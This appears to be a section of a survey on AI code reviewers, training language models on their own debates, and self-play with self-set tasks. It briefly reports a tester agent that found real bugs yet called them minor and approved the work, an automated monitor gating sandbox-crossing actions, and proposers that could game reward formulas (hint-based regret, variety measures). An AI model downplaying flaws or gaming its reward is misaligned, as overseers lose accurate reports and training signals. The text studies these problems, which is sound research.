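OpenAI and Anthropic have both described separate reviewers inside their own coding systems. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer can search the whole repository and run the code, which gives it evidence that a debater reading only another agent's answer would lack. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz reported that giving the reviewer this wider context worked much better than giving it only the proposed change.

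OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it missed some bugs. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate suggests the comments are useful but doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

A reviewer can also act before any damage occurs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox, the restricted environment where Codex works. OpenAI says the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees, and that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than when people approve the actions themselves. After a refusal, Codex often finds a safer way to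 continue, so a false alarm may do little harm. The approval rate does not measure how many of the approved actions were harmful.

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which one agent plans an application, another writes it and a third tests it by clicking through the running program. This third agent needed several rounds of tuning, because at first it would find real problems, argue that they were minor and approve the work. Anthropic still found it much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make the agent that wrote the code criticize its own work.

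A single agent, given a one-sentence request for a video game maker, produced a program in which the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. The comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect, because the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features. Anthropic also didn't test whether spending the same money on repeated solo attempts and keeping the best one would have produced a working program.

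When Anthropic switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it replaced the repeated reviews with checks after the main build. The newer model could do more tasks reliably alone, and the reviewer was unnecessary overhead on those tasks. On harder work, the reviewer still found serious gaps. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on without recording any sound.

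## Training models on their own debates

Debate at run time does not change a model's weights, but training on debates could make the benefit last. The model might become a better debater, or it might give better answers on its own, which would make the debate unnecessary.

The methods share a basic loop. Copies of a model debate a set of questions, a program selects or scores their answers, and training adjusts the model's weights. The updated model can then debate the next set. To select or score answers, the program may use an answer key, a judge's verdict or the debaters' majority answer.

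There are also several ways to adjust the weights. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, makes the selected answers more probable. Preference training makes them more probable relative to rejected answers, and its most common form is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers and a program gives each one a reward. A popular version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. The "advantage" of answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

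$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If six of eight answers match the label and get a reward of 1, while the other two get 0, each of the six has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the other two has an advantage of −1.73.

### Debate, Train, Evolve

*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) used the debaters' consensus as the training label. In early tests with Du and colleagues' prompt, agents often dropped a right answer for a peer's confident wrong one, or preferred the longer of two explanations. The researchers therefore wrote a new prompt instructing each agent to look for errors in its own answer, criticize two peers, and change its answer only if it could add a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, the rate at which agents copied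 wrong answers without new reasoning fell from 0.28 to 0.13.

A debate ends when all agents agree, or after five rounds with a vote. The model then practises the same questions alone. If $y^*$ is the consensus and the model writes an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, its reward is

$$r = 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[y = y^*] + 0.5 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{right format}] + 0.5\, e^{-|y|/120}.$$

A well-formatted answer of 240 tokens receives a reward of about 2.57 if it matches the consensus and 0.57 if it doesn't. Format and brevity together add at most 1, so agreement matters most. GRPO updates the weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The updated model then replaces the previous one in the debates, for at most five cycles.

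The formula does not include the correct answer, but the implementation notes list an "answer correctness" reward without specifying whether it checks answers against the consensus or an answer key. It is therefore not entirely clear that the model was trained without correct answers.

The table shows accuracy for the original model, a three-agent debate, and a single model after one cycle of training. ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions.

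| Model (% right) | GSM-Plus | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 → 53.3 → 55.9 | 62.8 → 72.3 → 73.1 | 69.2 → 68.5 → 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8 → 68.0 → 69.5 | 84.1 → 85.1 → 86.1 | 83.5 → 84.6 → 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 → 74.2 → 74.7 | 90.7 → 91.2 → 88.3 | 87.2 → 91.6 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8 → 77.3 → 78.9 | 92.8 → 93.3 → 93.7 | 90.3 → 93.8 → 93.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7 → 51.1 → 53.8 | 72.6 → 73.8 → 75.1 | 73.1 → 76.2 → 77.2 |
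| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 → 60.8 → 66.2 | 81.7 → 82.2 → 86.8 | 77.7 → 85.1 → 86.5 |

Training raised accuracy by an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus and about 3 points on each of the other tests. The trained model did about as well as the debate, or slightly better, but needed only one answer per question.

The GSM-Plus gain may be inflated because the models may have trained on the test questions, though without being given the answers. GSM-Plus has 10,552 questions, eight variants of each of the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set. The training pool is exactly that size, so it probably includes the 2,400 test questions. When models trained on GSM8K instead, they gained 5.1 points on GSM-Plus, which is probably a better estimate.

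It is also unclear how much the debates contributed. Models trained on all the questions scored 4.4 points higher on average than models trained only on those that led to a debate, so the questions on which the agents agreed immediately evidently helped too. This doesn't show that the debates were useless, because the full set was larger. Srivastava and colleagues did not compare their method with training on the results of an ordinary vote.

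Some models did worse on tests they weren't trained for. After training on GSM8K, the smallest Qwen model lost 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 3.9 points on ARC-Challenge after training on GSM-Plus. Models with at least 7 billion parameters lost at most 0.2 points on these other tests. A second cycle of training raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points and often lowered it. Sampling at a temperature of 0.4 instead of 1 roughly halved how much the second cycle changed the smallest model, and prevented much of the loss in accuracy.

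### Keeping the agents different

When copies of one model debate and the model trains on their consensus, their answers grow more alike, which leaves them less to debate. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains six separate models from the same starting point. Three "generators" write the first answers, and three "critics" revise them in the next round. The final majority answer again serves as the label. Each generator is trained only on its own first answers that match the majority. Each critic is trained on its own debates that end on the majority answer, including some where it started with a different one.

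The table compares the methods on easier competition problems, after one cycle of training on 500 questions. The error margins are about two points.

| Model (% right) | Alone | Alone, after training | Debate | Debate, one trained model | Debate, six trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 4B | 45.6 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
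| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 | 48.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

Training separate models beat training one model in all four cases, and also on GSM8K and arithmetic. That consistency is more convincing than any single gap. But a trained model answering alone still scored lower than a debate between untrained models, so training did not replace debate here, although it did for Srivastava and colleagues.

The advantage grew with further cycles. Over five cycles, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral's from 22.5% to 28.2%, whereas a single trained model peaked after the first cycle and then declined. Subramaniam and colleagues measured the probability each critic assigned to the others' responses. It fell with training, which suggests that the critics were developing different ways of reasoning. But the method requires training, storing and running six models instead of one.

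### An actor and a critic with an answer key

*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains just two agents, an actor that answers and a critic that comments. It uses known right answers instead of a consensus. At each point in a discussion, the system generates a normal response and two others, one prompted to support the right answer and the other to support a wrong one. It then simulates the next round several times from each response to estimate how often the actor ends up right.

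Suppose a normal response leads to the right answer in 40% of simulations, and a response steered towards the right answer does so in 80%. Training then uses the steered response as the preferred example and the normal one as the rejected example. If a response steered towards a wrong answer lowers the rate to 10%, the normal response becomes the preferred one. The system discards pairs whose success rates differ only slightly. This trains an agent to make comments that lead to the right final answer, even if the comments don't contain an answer.

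Training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions to 88.7%, compared with 81.1% for an untrained debate among four copies. The trained critics disagreed more readily and gave more detailed reasons, while untrained ones tended to approve wrong answers. But training with correct labels does not always improve accuracy. Gemma-2 2B scored 51.0% on MMLU after training, compared with 57.8% for the untrained debate. Estornell and colleagues trained and tested each team on the same kind of question, so it is unknown whether the skills transfer.

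### Training to win before a judge

Researchers can also train a debater to persuade a judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used reading questions like those in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the judge could again read only the quoted parts of the story. One copy of Llama 3 8B defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, in two speeches each. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained to give realistic probabilities.

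The debaters first imitated transcripts of people and GPT-4. In self-play, whenever it was the training debater's turn, the system sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. Each speech's reward $r$ was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's side. The target probability of preferring speech 0 over speech 1 was

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_0 - r_1)}}.$$

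If the judge's confidence was 70% after one speech and 50% after the other, the training target was an 80% preference for the first speech. Ordinary DPO would use only which speech won. The reward did not depend on which side was right.

After self-play training, debaters won 67% of their debates against other versions of the model, up from 31%. In debates between identical copies on 433 questions, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. The gain is small but statistically significant (p < 0.000001), and it supports the claim that training debaters to win can help a judge find the truth.

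Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, which argue without an opponent. Training made them more persuasive too, raising the rate at which the judge accepted their answer from 36% to 50%, but it did not make the judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much text, while consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. The debaters' success also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge much better than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

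However, most of the benefit of debate came from showing judges evidence for both sides, and the debaters' refutations did not seem to help. Averaged over the stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with a debate. With two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, they were right 75% of the time. Judges were also as accurate with one-speech debates, which leave no chance to reply, as with two-speech debates.

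### Preparing a reasoning model for debate

Developers usually train reasoning models to solve problems alone and reward them for answers that a program can verify. Liu and colleagues theorize that gains from debate depend on private critique, so they added practice at choosing between conflicting solutions to improve that critique.

The model writes eight solutions to a math problem. The system takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, shuffles them, and asks the model for a final answer. If the order were fixed, the model could learn to choose by position, because the most common answer is usually more likely to be right. Both the original solutions and the final answers earn +1 if right and −1 if wrong.

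The table gives average accuracy on four math tests for five agents, before and after one exchange.

| Model (% right, vote → debate) | Ordinary training | With self-debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 33.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 → 53.6 | 56.7 → 61.6 |

After training, debate added 3.5 and 4.9 points for the two larger models, up from almost nothing. This is some of the best evidence that debate is a skill a model can learn. It doesn't show whether debate beats voting with the same amount of computation, because the debate used ten answers and the vote used five. With votes of 32 answers on three of the tests and four answers on the other, the trained 8B model averaged 65.0%, more than it did with debate.

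The trained 8B model also improved when answering alone, from 52.7% to 56.3%. Some of this gain may come from extra practice, since self-debate doubled the number of answers the model wrote per training question. Another 2026 method, *MADA-RL*, applies reinforcement learning to small models in separate generator and critic roles.

### Putting the debate inside one model

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer the benefit of debate to a single model that answers alone. Five copies of a large model, such as Qwen3-32B, debated each question. The system kept reasoning that led to the answer in an answer key, and favoured cases in which a copy corrected its own mistake after criticism. A smaller model was then trained on these examples.

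In the simplest version, the small model imitates the reasoning. In the second, it learns several different solutions to each problem. The third version trains a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, and then uses its scores as rewards in GRPO. This version was the most dependable. The gains from the other two varied by dataset.

Across the methods, the small models improved by 4.8% on average and came close to the accuracy of a debate. They typically gained 4 to 6% on the kind of question they had trained on, but only 1 to 3% on others. They improved least on medical questions, which depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The main comparisons don't include a small model trained on the large model's solo answers, so part of the gain may come from the stronger teacher rather than the debate.

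### When the majority supplies the label

An answer key prevents a wrong consensus from becoming a training target. Without one, the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then makes a popular wrong answer more likely, so that it wins the next vote by a larger margin and becomes harder to correct.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, three copies vote independently, and training makes the model's chance of being right equal to the vote's. If that chance is $p$, it becomes

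$$p' = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

Over three cycles of training a model on its own debates, accuracy that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 72% and 80%, while accuracy that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28% and 20%. The model becomes more consistent in both cases.

Researchers have observed this kind of collapse in training on votes without debate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on competition problems that were far too hard for it. Almost all the majority labels were wrong, and agreement rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts, using the majority of its own eight answers as the label. The model became more consistent but less accurate on types of chart it had not trained on. For scatter plots, where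 the majority had already been wrong, it gave the wrong answer more consistently, though the size of the effect varied between runs.

Yet training can work even when most labels are wrong. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model debate for two rounds. They then trained the copies, without an answer key, to favour the reasoning behind the majority answer over the reasoning behind minority answers. The table shows their results for Llama 8B.

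| Test (% right) | Before | Imitation | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, debate | 32.8 | 34.1 | 45.9 | 59.7 |
| MATH, alone | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 46.0 |
| GSM8K, debate | 74.0 | 66.3 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| GSM8K, alone | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

Before training, the majority answer was right on only a third of the MATH questions. If the training questions were about as hard, roughly two thirds of the labels were wrong. Accuracy still rose by 27 points. A limit of 256 tokens per answer may have exaggerated the gain, since a model can improve just by learning to finish within the limit. Samanta and colleagues report that improvements remained without it.

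*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A wrong label pushes the weights in a wrong direction, but if the mistakes on different questions are unrelated, these pushes mostly cancel out over a large batch. The pushes from right labels add up because they reinforce the same useful behavior. In five models, updates from majority labels pointed in the same direction as updates from true answers, within measurement error, though training on true answers still gave better results. If this explanation is right, a mistake that recurs across questions, such as a shared misconception, is more dangerous than a high error rate.

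The training method also matters. Samanta and colleagues found that imitation was the weakest method and lowered Llama 8B's solo accuracy on GSM8K by 16 points. Srivastava and colleagues found that imitation made two of three models worse on GSM-Plus, while GRPO improved all three. The two groups disagree about whether GRPO or DPO is better, but both found that learning from a contrast between answers was safer than imitating the majority.

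Other safeguards use the strength of the agreement. With rewards of 1 and 0, if a share $f$ of the answers match the label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of

$$\hat{A}^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

When a model is trained to match the most common of its own answers, each matching answer is reinforced with a weight of 0.5 if 80% of the answers agree and 2 if only 20% do, so weak agreement makes the weight four times as large. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes rewarding the most common answer only when it has a large and clear lead. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives less weight to questions with little agreement and penalizes all the answers if agreement is very low.

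Such rules can filter out answers that win only a weak majority, but not wrong answers that win a strong one. They would have rated Bertalanič and Fortuna's debating copies as more reliable than those that revised alone, although the debaters were right less often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead gives more weight to answers that an external tool supports, which can overturn even a large majority. The tool adds information that the debaters lack, but this works only for questions that a tool can check.

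## Training models by self-play in games and self-set tasks

Training a model on its own majority answers can reinforce its mistakes. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because the rules of Go determined the winner of every game. Researchers have tried to give language models a similar external check. Some train a model by having it play games that have a winner. Others have one copy of a model, the proposer, set tasks for another copy, the solver, and usually check the answers with a program. In both cases, they hope the model will also get better at questions unlike those it trained on.

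### A word-guessing game

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained models on Adversarial Taboo, a conversation between an attacker and a defender. Only the attacker knows the secret word, and it tries to get the defender to say the word unknowingly without saying it first. The defender tries to work out the word and can end the game by announcing a guess, winning if the guess is right and losing if it is wrong. If neither player has won after five turns, the game is a tie. An attacker whose hints are too obvious gives the word away, so both players have to think about what the other can infer.

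A program can determine the winner by searching the text for the word. The game is zero-sum, so if the attacker's total reward is $R$, the defender's is $-R$. One model plays both sides, with a different prompt for each.

The two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, could not follow the rules reliably at first, so Cheng and colleagues had them imitate games played by GPT-4. They then ran three epochs of self-play. In each epoch, a frozen copy of the model played one game against itself for each of the 50,000 most common English words, excluding words such as "the". They then trained the model to make the winner's messages more probable. They left out the loser's messages because learning from negative rewards made training unstable. They also mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to protect the model's other skills.

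The improvement from self-play carried over to reasoning tests, but it was small. LLaMA-2-7B's average over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after self-play. Baichuan-2-13B's rose from 54.2 to 55.5 and then to 56.8. With further training on only the instruction examples after imitation, LLaMA reached 51.2 and Baichuan 55.8, so self-play probably contributed about 1.4 points for LLaMA and 1 point for Baichuan.

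Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between the players, because models trained on two cooperative guessing games scored lower. Their figures support this only weakly. Self-play in Twenty Questions raised LLaMA's average from 46.4 to 47.8, almost as much as the first epoch of Taboo, which raised it from 50.2 to 51.7. The Twenty Questions model finished lower because its imitation stage had already lowered its average by nearly 3 points. Self-play in the other game, Guess My City, lowered the average slightly, and Cheng and colleagues suspect the game's narrow range of topics was the reason.

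### SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) skips the imitation stage and trains a model against itself in three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a bluffing game with three cards) and a simple negotiation. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. It receives a reward only when the game ends: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training updates the model after every batch of games, so its opponent improves at the same rate.

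Using one model for both sides creates a difficulty. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side says less about the quality of the moves. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average $b$ of the rewards for each role in each game, and trains on the difference

$$A = R - b.$$

If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning after about 200 training steps, which Liu and colleagues call "thinking collapse", and lost its gains on other tests.

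With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had not trained on any such questions. The same model reached 39.7% when it was instead trained to imitate 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 39.5% to 49.6%. Training on poker alone raised the 4B model's average to 43.4%, so the other two games added only about a point.

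Training on a three-card poker game helped surprisingly much with mathematics, possibly because some habits carried over. Liu and colleagues found that the model worked through cases and calculated expected values in both its poker transcripts and its mathematical answers. Base models, which have had no instruction training, may also gain just by learning to reason at length and finish with a usable answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already had instruction training, improved by only 2 points.

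### Opponents and objectives

AlphaGo Zero always played an opponent as strong as itself, and an evenly matched opponent seems to matter for language models too. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on six games against opponents ranging from random play to a strong tree search. Training against itself gave the best results, including a win rate of 54.8% against GPT-4, with ties counted as half a win. Against the strongest search, the untrained model won 5.4% of the time, which left few good moves to learn from. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the moves from games against a weaker search program until there were as many as in self-play, but this did not help. They measured success only at the games.

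Conversation is rarely a contest with one winner, though. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide some books, hats and balls that each values differently. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. When the players' items are worth $X$ and $Y$ to them, the first player's reward is

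$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y,$$

and the second player's is $Y + \lambda X$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes the game cooperative, 0 makes each player care only about its own items, and −1 makes the game zero-sum. After each round of 500 games, GPT-3.5 trained on the dialogues that had scored above average.

Ten rounds of self-play raised the model's average score from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative game and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the semi-competitive one ($\lambda = 0$). With human partners, its scores rose from 4.6 to 11.6 and from 0.8 to 4.9, respectively. In the zero-sum game, the model learned to reach agreements with itself but did no better against GPT-4. These results are almost the reverse of what self-play theory predicts, since its guarantees apply to zero-sum games.

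Much of the gain came from learning to complete the game. In the semi-competitive game, GPT-3.5 at first reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games, so its average score of 0.4 amounts to roughly 5.9 points per agreement. After self-play, it reached agreement in 96.4% of games and scored about 6.0 points per agreement, so its deals were hardly any better. In the cooperative game, the score per agreement rose from about 10 to 13. When Liao and colleagues started from a model already trained on example games, self-play added much less, and performance peaked after two rounds.

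None of these methods includes a tree search, which gave AlphaGo Zero much of its strength. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used one indirectly. They trained separate board-game programs by self-play and recorded each program's preferred move, the alternatives and the likely replies. They checked these records by replaying them, then turned them into written explanations for a language model to learn from. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1% to 36.6% on six mathematics tests. The language model never plays the games that produce the training data, so its own mistakes can't enter that data, but each game needs its own search program.

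### Tasks that a program can check

Games limit a model to the skills they exercise. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the model invent its own tasks and used a Python interpreter to check the answers. Each task comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might double the sum of a list, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 12. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program produce 12, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter runs the proposed program to get the right output, so nobody has to supply an answer key.

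One model is both proposer and solver. The solver earns 1 for a right answer. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the task $n$ times and calculates the share of successes, $\bar r$. The proposer then earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1, \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but as written it pays most for a task that the solver manages only once. The optimum moves towards the middle because nobody can know in advance how many attempts will succeed. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the proposer can expect

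$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

The second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a task's average value is highest, at 0.65, when the solver gets it right about 25% of the time. The average value is 0.29 at a success rate of 5%, 0.50 at 50% and 0.10 at 90%.

Such tasks are useful because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to do better than others. Under GRPO, if all eight attempts at a task get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens at least 66% of the time when the solver has a 5% chance of success, because all eight attempts fail, but less than 1% of the time when it has a 50% chance.

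The method raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 15.2 for the version specialized in code, even though every training task was about code. On code and mathematics combined, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on human-written questions. That lead is small compared with the gains over the untrained models, so the main advantage is that the method needs no human-written questions. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3B code model to 13.2 for a 14B one.

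### Aiming for middling difficulty

Later systems target the middle more directly. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, who train agents to call software tools, give the full reward for difficulty when between 25 and 75% of attempts succeed. Outside that band, the reward falls off along a bell curve, and it is zero if no attempt succeeds. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, who train agents on long tasks in simulated environments, use

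$$1 - |2\bar r - 1|,$$

which is highest when exactly half of the attempts succeed. The table compares the three rewards for difficulty.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | Tool-R0 | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

The shape of the reward affects performance. Tool-R0's average fell by 4.3 points without the reward for difficulty, and by 3.7 points when the target difficulty band was kept but the reward dropped to zero just outside it. With such a sharp cut-off, a proposer whose tasks are slightly too hard gets no signal that it is close.

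### Tasks that the solver marks itself

R-Zero, a 2025 method by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, has no program to check its answers. A proposer writes reasoning problems, the solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The proposer's difficulty reward has the same form as Explorer-Zero's, except that $\bar r$ is the share of answers that match the label. This reward is therefore highest when half the answers match.

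Agreement among the solver's answers can be a poor sign of correctness. If half of its answers to a question share one mistake, 20% are right and the rest are scattered, the proposer gets the full reward and the solver trains on the wrong answer. An ambiguous question with no right answer can produce the same pattern.

Rewarding the proposer for questions that leave the solver uncertain also makes majority-vote labels less reliable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the solver answers it nine times, with the majority answer becoming the label. If each answer is right 80% of the time, the label is right 98% of the time. At 60% the label is right 73% of the time, and at 50% it is right half the time. The better the proposer gets at finding hard questions, the more wrong labels the solver learns from. A verifier avoids this problem because a program's output does not depend on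 how hard the solver finds it to predict.

### Agents that use tools

In Tool-R0, the proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call. For example, a request to book a flight might need a call with the right dates and number of passengers. A program checks that the tool is on the list, that the call has all its required arguments and that their values appear in the request. These checks cannot show whether the call does what the user wanted, so the method also discards tasks unless the solver's answers consistently agree with the proposer's.

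After three rounds of Tool-R0's self-play training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average on five tests of tool use rose from 24.9% to 47.3%. (Acikgoz and colleagues report an average of 47.84%, but their five scores give the lower figure.) The best of four models trained on existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples averaged 46.1%. Tool-R0's lead depends on one test, SealTool, where it scored 83.0% to the other model's 72.8%. Without that test, it would be about a point behind. Matching curated data without using any is still impressive, but stronger models gained much less, with both 3B models improving by about 5 points.

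Tool-R0 trains its proposer and solver as separate models. When they shared weights, the average score fell by 17 points. Acikgoz and colleagues think inventing varied requests and making precise tool calls require conflicting changes to the weights. SPIRAL and Absolute Zero both share weights, so sharing can't be harmful in general, but it seems to need careful balancing of the two roles.

### Environments written as code

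Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have the proposer write an entire environment as a Python program, with hidden state, several turns and its own scoring rules. A simple example is a word game that tells the player after each guess which letters are right. The proposer also writes a hint $h$. If $\bar r(e)$ is the solver's average reward in environment $e$, the proposer's main reward is

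$$r_D(e) = \bar r(e \mid h) - \bar r(e),$$

which Liu and colleagues call hint-based regret. An environment that the solver masters without help earns nothing, because the hint can't improve on success. An impossible one earns nothing either. In one environment, about tuning audio, the average reward was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, for a regret of 0.35.

A proposer could exploit this formula by hiding a password in the environment and revealing it in the hint, which would earn the maximum regret but teach the solver nothing. The prompt forbids hints that give away the answer, and regret makes up only 40% of the final reward. The other 60% depends on the solver winning between 40% and 60% of the time without help.

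Training on these games raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's average on eight tests from 50.2% to 58.3%. The same model reached 53.0% when it trained on RLVE, a set of 400 human-designed environments. Most of the improvement from the games was on four sets of computer-generated puzzles, where scores rose by 13 points on average. Scores on the other four tests, which covered competition mathematics, science and programming, rose by about 3 points on average. In a separate run with simulated tools, the model's average on three tests of tool use rose from 53.3% to 61.1%.

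### Long tasks with partial credit

When only completion is rewarded, an agent that fails at the last step of a long task scores zero, the same as one that did nothing. Explorer-Zero gives partial credit by having the proposer complete its own task first. The proposer explores a simulated home or a set of phone apps, announces a task and carries it out, saving the state of the environment at useful points. The final saved state is used to check whether the solver succeeded, and the earlier ones become subtasks. A solver that fails the task but completes two of three subtasks earns 2/3.

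Partial credit for subtasks lets the solver learn even when every attempt fails, as long as some get further than others. By the end of training on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, about 22% of attempts received no credit, compared with 39% without subtasks.

With self-play, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 17.1% to 85.1% on household tasks and from 7.0% to 42.9% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. On AppWorld, a 30B model improved from 25.2% to 59.7%. The strongest rival self-play method, which uses a fixed proposer, scored 66.4%, 35.7% and 51.9% on the same three sets of tasks. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks did better than either, with 95.7%, 49.6% and 62.7%, but such tasks are expensive, and AppWorld's took five months of human work. Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks did best, though the extra 200 training steps may account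 for some of that advantage.

### Narrow tasks and exploited rewards

Proposers tend to repeat what has worked. SPADE normally gives its proposer a fresh document on mathematics or science each time. Without these documents, the 30B model wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row late in training. By one measure of variety, every 100 of its environments were equivalent to only 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had documents.

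Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found a similar effect without any training. When they asked models for 1,000 questions without giving them examples, even the most varied set contained the equivalent of 12 distinct kinds. Drawing examples from a pool of 175 human-written instructions raised this to 29. "Zero data" self-play therefore seems to work better with some outside material, even unlabelled material.

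Rewarding a proposer for variety is less reliable, because it can learn to satisfy the variety measure without writing better tasks. SPADE cites a 2026 experiment by Ivison in which this happened. Explorer-Zero rewards its proposer for each subtask, which could encourage padding, so a filter rejects tasks with near-identical subtasks. The reward seems to have worked as intended, since a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task with the reward than without it.

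Formal proof is the strictest check on an answer. In 2026, Wilf and colleagues used formal verification to check solutions to programming problems that a proposer had written. But a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving, and a proposer can generate endless trivial theorems that are correct. Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving method, also from 2026, therefore adds a separate, frozen model called the Guide, which scores the proposer's conjectures. According to Liu and colleagues, the Guide is meant to curb collapse, so even perfect verification evidently did not prevent it.

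### Plateaus and computation

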